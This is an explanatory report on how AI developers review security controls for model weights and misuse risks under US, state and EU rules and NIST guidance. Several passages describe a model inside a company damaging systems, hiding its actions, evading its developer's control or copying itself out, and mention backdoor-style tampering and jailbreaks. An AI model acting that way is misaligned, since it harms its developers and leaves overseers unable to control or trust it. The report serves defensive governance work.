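# How AI developers review their security controls against the misuse risks governments have named

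## What a review of security controls is and where the demand came from

A review of security controls at an AI developer checks whether the company's protections match the harm its models could do. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a short list of dangers that governments have named, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with cyberattacks. Reviewers work out what a model could contribute to each danger, what protections exist against it, and whether those protections work when tested.

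A control is any measure that lowers a risk. A guarded door at a data centre is a physical control, encryption is a technical one, and a rule that two people must approve any copy of a sensitive file is an organisational one. AI developers use "safeguard" more narrowly, for a control on what users can get a model to do, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering dangerous output, or banning an abusive account. A company can have strong safeguards but weak physical security, or the reverse.

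Much of what a developer has to protect is in the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the model gives useful answers, and they are then stored as a file. A model with 50 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, though the largest models need more room. Copying the weights takes almost none of the vast computing needed to train them. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the company's permission or knowledge.

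### Three routes to harm

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids most of the company's safeguards, because output filters, usage logs and account bans run on the company's servers. The copy keeps the model's trained refusals, but the thief can retrain it until it no longer refuses. The company also cannot recall the copy. Controls against theft therefore have to work before a copy exists. They include limits on which staff and machines can read the weights, encryption, secure buildings, and alarms on large outgoing transfers.

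In misuse through ordinary access, the misuser opens an account, types requests and reads the answers as any customer does, perhaps with the help of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Even perfect protection of the model's weights against theft would not prevent this. Prevention depends on whether the model refuses, whether a filter catches what the model fails to refuse, and whether anyone at the company notices a pattern across many conversations. The company can still close the account and improve the filter for everyone, but it cannot take back answers the misuser has already read.

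Harm can also begin with a model running inside the company. Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and operate computers, often before public release, and this work requires real permissions. A model might damage systems, move data where it should not go or conceal what it has done, because its training went wrong or an intruder tampered with it. Companies design most anti-theft controls with human thieves in mind and most safeguards with customers in mind, so both can miss this. More suitable controls resemble those used against insider threats, meaning harm by employees or contractors with legitimate access. They include narrow permissions, isolated test environments, logs that the model cannot edit, and staff with the authority to stop a run.

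These routes can combine. An employee might steal the weights for a foreign government, and a model with broad internal access might send them out itself. Testing each route separately is still useful, because controls that work against one may not work against the others. Some developers publish their weights deliberately. Theft of a published model is not a concern for them, and filters on their own servers don't affect copies that run elsewhere, so the case for release depends heavily on what the model can do.

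### Executive Order 14110

The US government turned these concerns into reporting duties with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also covers subjects such as jobs, privacy and civil rights. It matters for security reviews because of one definition and one set of reporting duties.

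The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers models that developers train on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), for use in a wide range of contexts, and that have at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The three examples given are "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want CBRN weapons, powerful offensive hacking through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and "evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation.

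These dangers are distinct from the routes by which they could arise. Someone could get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack from a stolen copy of a model or through a customer account. Evasion of human control is most closely related to harmful action by a model inside the company. A reviewer needs the list of dangers to judge how bad an outcome could be, and the list of routes to work out which controls could prevent it.

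A model meets the definition even when its developer supplies it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. Theft is a good reason for drafting the definition this way, because a model that refuses dangerous requests on the company's website is still dangerous on a thief's computer. Developers therefore have to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, and separately measure how well the safeguards work. A single test of the finished product can't show whether a reassuring result comes from a weak model or a good filter.

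Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report on:

- their training activities, including the physical and cybersecurity protections that kept the training process safe from tampering by sophisticated attackers;
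- who owned and possessed the model weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them;
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would in order to find its flaws, along with whatever the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming as part of a wider assignment that also produced its draft on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1. Until the red-teaming guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on a shorter list of subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The interim list left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are in the definition, so a company could have met the interim requirement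 without testing for every danger that put its model in the category.

Officials also needed a way to tell which models counted before anyone had tested them, so they set an interim threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order separately covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum, and real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum.

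The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, describes such a compute threshold as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and notes that a later US export rule on model weights also relied on one. The proxy is attractive because a company can count training operations in advance, but it measures danger only indirectly. An efficiently trained model could fall below the threshold and still help an attacker, while a very large one could be poor at everything on the government's list. The threshold is therefore useful for deciding which companies to question, but it doesn't replace questioning them.

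### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, first collected information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, it proposed replacing the one-off survey with regular collections (Federal Register, 2024).

A company that had done a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify BIS by email on a fixed date each quarter. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop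 reporting. Owners of very large computing clusters would have faced the same schedule.

BIS set four topics for its questions: training activities and the protections around them; ownership and protection of the weights; red-team results and the company's response; and any other information about the safety and reliability of the models or about risks to national security. The first three repeat the duties in Biden's order almost word for word. The bureau reserved the right to go beyond these topics.

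Few companies would have been directly affected. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the work. Split among 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, a modest load for the "well-resourced technology companies" the bureau had in mind.

The bureau justified the rule partly by the military's needs as a customer, because the Defense Production Act required it to tie the rule to the defence industry. Its notice therefore discusses at length whether contractors could rely on AI models in weapons, sensors and security software, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate those models. It turns only towards the end to foreign adversaries and non-state actors, and to the need for adequate safeguards against the "theft or misuse" of models. That phrase separates the first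 two routes to harm, though BIS did not develop the distinction.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, pointed out that companies chose what to share and when under voluntary commitments, whereas the rule would have let BIS choose the questions. Companies that did not comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties. Opponents objected to this compulsion. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called the rule an abuse of a Korean War-era statute and warned that it would burden developers, hold back innovation and put proprietary information at risk.

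Both sides were arguing about compulsory disclosure. The rule set no minimum level of protection, so a company with poor security could have complied in full by describing it accurately and on time. BIS left open whether the protections were good enough for the model, which is the central question in a review of controls.

### What became of the order and the rule

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as his later letter to Congress confirms (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). On 23 January he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance.

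Commerce had not adopted the reporting rule by 20 July 2026, more than 22 months after the proposal. The rule would have added a section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys. On that date, eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated online copy of the regulations, showed that part ending at section 702.6. The same part still requires companies to answer the government's industrial surveys, so Commerce can ask them for information, but without the rule they have no standing duty to report every quarter.

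### Why the two questions outlived the order

In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the BIS proposal, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said it would help officials understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". The proposal is about both what a model can do and how well the company protects it.

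Knowing how secure a model is has little use without knowing how dangerous it is, and vice versa. Suppose a company reports that stealing its weights would take a skilled criminal gang several months. That is ample protection for a model that writes passable marketing copy, but it may be far too little for one that could guide an amateur through the hard parts of building a weapon, because the thieves could include a state. Likewise, a finding that a model is dangerous is little guide to the actual risk until someone knows who can reach the model and under what restrictions. Revoking the order ended a duty to report, but judging the risk still requires both kinds of information.

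California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws that require large developers, now or soon, to show how they manage severe risks and protect their models. US federal policy has been less consistent since 2025. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the Trump administration, notes that a presidential order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed public access to them. The think tank calls this a contradiction, but it does show that an administration opposed to licensing was willing to restrict particular models. The following month Representative Jay Obernolte put his name to a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full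 title includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting".

A developer that can answer both questions with evidence is reasonably prepared for any of these demands. A developer that waits for a final federal rule may not get one, because a proposed rule stalled and a president revoked the order behind it.

### The steps of a review

1. List the legal duties and other commitments that apply to the company and its models.
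2. Judge what each model could add to the named dangers, with its safeguards off.
3. Test the controls against theft of the weights, misuse through ordinary access, and harmful action by models inside the company.
4. Compare the controls that each risk calls for with those that exist and work, and note the gaps.
5. Decide whether to fix each gap, restrict the model or accept the remaining risk, and record who decided.
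6. Submit the evidence and the decisions to outside checks, and repeat the review when the model, the threats or the law change.

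## Turning laws and government guidance into a list of requirements

The review starts with a requirements register, a table that links each legal duty to a risk, a control, evidence, an owner and a date. The register is useful because the people who run a control usually work in a different department from those who answer to regulators for it. An engineer who wants to retire an old access system can see which legal duties it helps meet, and a lawyer can see whether the company has evidence that it complies with a given clause.

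Most of the rows come from four texts. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The fourth is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how a developer can meet its safety duties under the EU's AI Act.

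### Why to work from the statutes

Legal summaries are useful for finding duties, but they omit detail and go out of date. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a commentary from around the time the act was signed in December 2025, put the threshold for harm at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. Legislators then repealed the original article and replaced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its threshold is more than 50 people, so a list of requirements based on the commentary would now be wrong on this point.

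The summaries of the Illinois law disagree in smaller ways. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The difference doesn't matter because no deadline runs from the signature. The starting date matters more. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the beginning of 2027 for both the New York and Illinois regimes, but both law firms add that some Illinois duties don't start until 2028.

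The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, settles the dates duty by duty:

- The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (section 99).
- From the same day, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency (section 18).
- The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework, including its part on model weights, starts on 1 January 2028 (section 10(a)).
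- The annual audit also starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, if that is later (section 10(d)).

The Act sets no separate start date for transparency reports on new models, so that requirement begins when the Act takes effect in 2027. For a year, a large developer's report will have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Most developers of that size will already have written such a framework for California.

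### Who has to comply

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model just below the threshold can cross it with further training. A developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

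Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, and the state clauses on securing weights are part of that duty. A well-funded start-up could train an enormous model before earning much revenue, and it would have to publish little more than a short report with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to the findings in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, the aim is to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier". But because the test is based on revenue, it also spares a small company at the frontier, whose weights could be as dangerous as a large developer's.

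New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, wherever the company is based. It exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) suggests starting with a coverage memorandum that records the model's classification, the computing assumptions, affiliates' revenue, connections to New York and any exceptions. A similar memorandum is a sensible first document for other jurisdictions too, because every later row in the list of requirements depends on what it records.

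The EU threshold is ten times lower. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the AI Act's safety duties apply to every frontier company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. A company that declines, as Meta had by January 2026, must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company do a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's, so it still needs the Code in its register.

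| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owes the main duties** | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same tests as California | Signatories with models at or above 10^25 operations |
| **Named risks** | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evasion of control | The same | The same | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
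| **Model weights** | Describe security practices and follow them | Describe them in detail and follow them | As in California | Name the attackers, then adopt controls that stop them |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and weights 1 January 2028 | Expected since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

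The EU fines come from the AI Act, since the Code is only a way of complying with it. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is €300 million. The highest state penalty for a single violation is $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. New York and Illinois can add $1,000 for each day without a required disclosure statement. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

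### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three states define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

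- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition narrows the cyber category considerably. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in hospital software, checks each result and launches the attack itself. More than 50 people might die, but the incident probably falls outside the definition because a human supervised the work throughout. Biden's order had no such limit in its description of offensive hacking, and the Code doesn't have one either. Kodama and Chen list the Code's category as cyber offence and California's as autonomous cyberattacks. A company that based the scope of its cyber tests on California's definition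 could leave out the most familiar kind of misuse, in which a skilled person uses a model to work faster.

The CBRN category has a different limit. Biden's order concerned models that lower the barrier for non-experts, while the states refer to "expert-level assistance". These often overlap, because expert guidance lowers the barrier for an amateur. But a model might raise a beginner to the level of a competent student, which would matter for some weapons but arguably would not count as expert-level assistance.

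The numerical limits also need careful reading. Exactly 50 deaths would not qualify. A fall in a company's share price would not qualify either, because all three laws exclude lost equity value from property damage. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident is harder to apply. If copies of a model tricked 200,000 people out of $10,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the frauds counted as a single incident.

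Legislators excluded lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and information already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The last exclusion is the most relevant to a security review. It clearly applies to a paragraph that a model repeats from a chemistry textbook. It is much less clear whether it applies to a working procedure that a model assembles from fifty papers while correcting the user's mistakes, since every fact may be public even if the assembled procedure is not. A cautious reviewer would assume the exclusion does not apply to such help and keep a record of what testers could find without the model.

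The Code covers harmful manipulation, which the states leave out. The AI Act's concept of systemic risk also sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of monetary damage, so a developer can't end a European assessment by finding that a plausible disaster would injure only 40 people.

The safest approach is to describe each risk in the register in its widest form and then note which laws cover it. For example, the entry for "cyberattack with a model's help" would note that European law imposes a duty covering the whole risk, while state law imposes one only where the model acts without supervision. A company that used the narrowest definitions would have to rebuild its tests whenever a wider one applied.

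### What the texts require for model weights

California requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat is internal or external. The Illinois statute and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, use the same words. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these practices, while New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles them.

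"Unreleased" excludes weights that a company has published for anyone to download. On the most natural reading, it still includes the weights of a model that customers use through a website, because the company has given them access to the model but has not released the weights. "Modification" extends the duty beyond theft to tampering, such as when an intruder retrains a model to misbehave on a certain signal.

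The phrase "cybersecurity practices" may not cover physical security. The original RAISE Act, as Mondaq summarised it, called for "reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections". The weights clause in the final version omits both "reasonable" and "physical", so a company could describe its encryption and network defences but leave out the guards and locks at its data centres. A reviewer should include them anyway, because a thief can carry weights out on a drive.

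Under Measure 6.1 of the EU Code, a signatory first defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its protections are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and expected capabilities. Under Measure 6.2, it then adopts "appropriate security mitigations" to meet that goal. The signatory may phase these in as a model becomes more capable during development.

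The order makes the result testable. If a company names a corrupt system administrator as an attacker, a reviewer can ask whether the chosen controls would stop one. Without a named attacker, the reviewer can't tell whether the list of controls is long enough. The reference to expected capabilities also means the company should revisit its goal before training a stronger model, since a more valuable file attracts more capable thieves.

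Appendix 4 of the Code groups the controls into five families:

- **General security:** protection of networks and accounts, defences against phishing and infected portable devices, and prompt software updates.
- **Protection of unreleased weights:** a record of every stored copy, encryption, and limits on physical access to the machines that hold them.
- **Hardened interfaces:** restrictions on which people and software can reach the weights, and review of the software that does.
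- **Insider threats:** screening of staff, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself out.
- **Security assurance:** outside reviews, simulated attacks and monitoring that show whether the other controls work.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The register should therefore record the objective alongside each measure, so that reviewers can later judge whether a substitute achieves it.

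### One clause in the register

California's clause on model weights, section 22757.12(a)(7) of the Business and Professions Code, applies to sufficiently large developers. It covers two kinds of harm, modification and transfer, and two kinds of attacker, internal and external. That makes four cases, and a control may work in only some of them. For example, encrypting stored files stops an outsider who steals a disk, but it does little against an engineer whose job includes access to the key. A developer that copied the clause into a single row and wrote "encryption" beside it would therefore miss most of its content.

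For the case of an insider who copies the weights, the row might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Duty** | Secure unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by internal parties: California 22757.12(a)(7); New York 1421(1)(g); Illinois 10(a)(7); EU Measures 6.1 and 6.2 |
| **Risk** | An employee or contractor copies the weights, and the recipient runs the model without the company's safeguards |
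| **Control** | The storage system releases weights only after two authorised people approve the transfer |
| **Evidence** | System settings; approval logs for the past quarter; the result of a test in which staff tried to copy weights with one approval |
| **Owner** | Head of infrastructure security |
| **Dates** | California and EU duties already apply; New York from 1 January 2027; Illinois from 1 January 2028; next test due in three months |

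The evidence column needs the most scrutiny. A written policy shows what the company intended, the settings show what it built, and the logs show whether people use the control. The failed attempt to copy with one approval shows that the control blocks what it is meant to block. Many registers would list only the policy because it is the easiest document to find.

One person should be responsible for the row. National Law Review assigns New York's framework duty to a team drawn from model safety, engineering, security, legal and management. A team suits the drafting because the framework affects all of those groups, but a single control with five owners is likely to go untested. The company chooses the three-month test date itself, since the states require it only to review the framework at least once a year.

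The clause also needs a row for publication, because the developer must publish a description of its practices and follow it. The evidence for this row is the published framework. The developer may redact details whose publication would weaken its security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

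The control row and the publication row must match. If the framework promises two approvals for every transfer and an engineer makes an emergency copy with only one, the developer has broken its own framework, which can cost up to $1 million in California. The person drafting the public text should ask the control's owner about exceptions before publication.

A separate clause in each state's law brings government guidance into the list of requirements, because it requires the framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Guidance such as NIST's draft on misuse risk is not binding by itself, but once a large developer promises in its framework to follow a particular practice from the draft, a state can enforce that promise. Marking every entry as statute, the company's own commitment, or advice helps staff know what they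 can change without breaking the law.

### Where one control serves several laws

The two-approval rule, encryption and access logs each count towards the requirements of all four texts, so one well-designed test of a control can supply the evidence for all four. City ordinances will rarely add rows to the list, because Illinois allows only the state to regulate frontier models and California overrides local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025.

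The same framework document can also serve California, New York and Illinois if the company writes it to New York's standard of detail, because where laws differ only in degree, meeting the strictest one also meets the others. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to check whether they can use their existing governance and risk documents for the New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows those of the other two states in definitions, thresholds and structure.

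Where they differ in kind, one control or document is not enough:

- An alarm on large outgoing transfers may detect a theft of weights for every jurisdiction, but the theft triggers different duties. Under the Code, it is reportable within five days. Under the state laws' clause on weights, it becomes a "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results.
- Tests of whether a model can attack computers by itself address the state definition. The Code also calls for an assessment of how much the model helps human attackers, and for a separate assessment of harmful manipulation.
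- New York and Illinois each require a disclosure statement with ownership details and contacts. New York's lasts two years and the Illinois one lasts a year, unless ownership or other reported facts change sooner. SB 53 has no equivalent.
- Illinois alone requires an annual independent audit, and it alone requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format.
- The Code treats a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat. The state clause refers to internal "parties", which may not include software, although another item in the same list covers models that get around oversight.

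Some models will also appear in only part of the register. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but below the American one. The company may still apply the same protections to it, but no US state could penalise the company under these laws for failing to do so.

### Do the laws require security or only its description?

Critics object that a company can satisfy these laws with good paperwork and mediocre security. The wording of the state laws largely supports this objection. The clause on model weights requires developers to describe their practices but sets no minimum standard for them. The penalties apply to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. California's legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency" and left collective safety to depend partly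 on developers taking due care.

The history of New York's RAISE Act supports the same conclusion. The word "reasonable" would have given the state's attorney general a standard to argue over in court, but the final text removed it from the clause on protecting model weights. Companies now have a reason to promise little, because an ambitious framework creates more ways to break the law than a vague one. New York's requirement of detail limits how vague a framework can be, but it doesn't stop a company from describing a weak control in detail.

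Enforcement is a further weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. This criticism of SB 53 is fair, but it applies less to the later laws, because Illinois added auditors with access to unredacted documents and New York created a dedicated office that can write rules. Still, the Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a developer complied with the Act, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a company could pass with a framework that sets its standards too low. New York's office looks unlikely to set a minimum level of security, because the law's examples of further rules concern reporting and publication.

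Disclosure still has some value, despite the objection. Large developers must "implement" and "comply with" the frameworks they publish, so they can now be penalized for breaking voluntary promises they could once drop quietly. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The frameworks must cover how the company reviews the adequacy of its controls before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Developers therefore have to consider whether their controls are adequate, although the law does not specify what counts as adequate.

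The Code comes closer to setting a required level of security. Signatories must include insiders and non-state outsiders in their list of attackers, and their controls must be good enough to meet the goal. But each company judges which other attackers to expect. Whether to defend against a major state's intelligence service is the most expensive decision in the field, and it is largely left to the company until a regulator disagrees.

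A company could thus mark every legal duty in its register as met while its model weights remained easy to steal. The register also needs rows for the company's own security aims, based on what its models can do.

### Federal bills pending in December 2026

Two bills before Congress in December 2026 could add federal requirements to the register: the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act, a July proposal for federal oversight. Neither creates a duty while it is pending, so both belong on a separate watch list.

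The main dispute is whether federal law should override state laws. A single national rule would spare developers from tracking three sets of deadlines and filings. But if Congress copied California's approach and barred states from going further, the Illinois audit and New York's requirement for detail would disappear. Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint about weak enforcement would then apply nationwide. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but an order cannot repeal a state statute.

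State laws already allow for some overlap with federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can also let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, but only if that standard includes substantially equivalent third-party audits. A federal law that required reports but not audits would not qualify, so the Illinois rows would stay in the register unless Congress expressly overrode the statute.

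## Judging how much a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks

Most of the duties in the register let the developer choose the level of protection, but it can't choose sensibly until it knows how much its model would help an attacker. Underestimating this leaves a dangerous model poorly guarded, while overestimating it means paying for unnecessary security and turning away biologists and security researchers with legitimate work. The developer also needs its first estimate early, because the model's weights can be stolen as soon as training starts.

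### The NIST draft and its seven objectives

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary method for making this judgement. It is the second public draft of the guidance known as NIST AI 800-1. The announcement that came with it, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gives the release date as 15 January 2025 and lists the main additions to the draft of July 2024: an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk, and longer ones on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The seven objectives are:

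1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before developing it.
2. Plan how to manage that risk, including what to do if the planned controls prove inadequate.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, where theft would add to the risk.
4. Measure the risk by testing what the model can do and whether people can get around its safeguards.
5. Put safeguards in place before release, and delay or restrict the release if they are not enough.
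6. Monitor for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

Assessing what a model can do falls under the first and fourth objectives, and the other objectives depend on that assessment. For instance, NIST notes that a developer may not need the highest grade of security for its model weights unless its assessment points to a threat from sophisticated, well-funded attackers.

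The draft covers only deliberate misuse by people, so a developer needs another method for assessing harm that begins with a model acting inside the company. The draft also has no appendix on radiological or nuclear weapons, although both are on the government's list.

### Anticipating what a model will be able to do

Before training, the developer has no model to test, so it looks for a proxy, a model already in use that probably has similar abilities. It collects evidence about how often people have misused the proxy, how useful it has been for real tasks, and how well its safeguards have worked. It then estimates how much the new model will differ. If the forecast is uncertain and includes dangerous abilities, NIST advises testing more often during training and planning for stronger controls.

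Proxies work badly when progress comes in jumps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A developer that had used the older model as its proxy would have badly underestimated the newer one.

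### Two threat profiles

The next step is to write threat profiles. Each describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they must complete, where the model helps, and what harm follows. One model ability can require several profiles, since a criminal gang and a foreign state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

Developers often describe potential attackers too vaguely, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details affect the choice of test. For example, an experiment that gives volunteers an afternoon with a model is weak evidence of what a group could do in a year.

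Two profiles in general terms might look like this:

| | Biological weapon | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | One person or a small group with little training and little money | A criminal group with moderate skill that wants ransom payments |
| **Harm** | Deaths and illness from the release of a known agent | Hospitals or utilities lose essential systems |
| **Chain of tasks** | Plan, obtain materials, produce, release | Choose targets, get in, spread through the network, disrupt services |
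| **Where the model helps** | Explaining specialist knowledge and diagnosing mistakes | Doing slow work automatically and supplying skills the group lacks |
| **Tools already available** | Search engines, published papers, older models | Ready-made attack software, models with published weights |
| **Barriers that remain** | Materials, equipment, practical skill, checks by suppliers | Updated software, monitoring, security staff who respond |
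| **How to test** | Harmless stand-in tasks, with and without the model | Simulated networks, and trials with human operators |

The row on remaining barriers helps most to keep a profile realistic. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST sorts barriers into technical, operational and motivational. A model can lower technical barriers by explaining and troubleshooting. It can't supply a laboratory, though it may help someone work out the minimum they would need. Motivational barriers are easy to overlook, but a person who would have given up may carry on if a model's continued help makes the project seem manageable.

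For cyberattacks, NIST describes three ways a model could increase harm. Automation lets the same attackers attempt more attacks, attainment raises the share of attacks that succeed, and accessibility lets people attack who otherwise could not. The criminal group in the table gains mainly from automation and attainment, while a profile of an unskilled loner would centre on accessibility.

### Estimating likelihood and impact

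The developer then estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be with the model, and compares this with what attackers could do using tools they already have. The difference is the model's marginal risk.

In NIST's example for common cyberattacks, a model fully automates a task that takes up 20% of the time attackers spend on each operation. Each operation then takes 80% as long, so the same people can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is a quarter of the present harm. For a type of crime that costs $4 billion a year, that would be another $1 billion. The real effect could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that take less work may attract more criminals.

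For rare disasters, the usual formula for marginal risk is the impact multiplied by the increase in likelihood. If an attack would kill 10,000 people and a model raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.15%, the marginal risk is five expected deaths a year. If the model raises the probability to 1%, the marginal risk is 90. Experts could easily disagree by that much, since there have been few biological attacks to learn from. NIST therefore recommends recording assumptions and disagreements along with the estimate.

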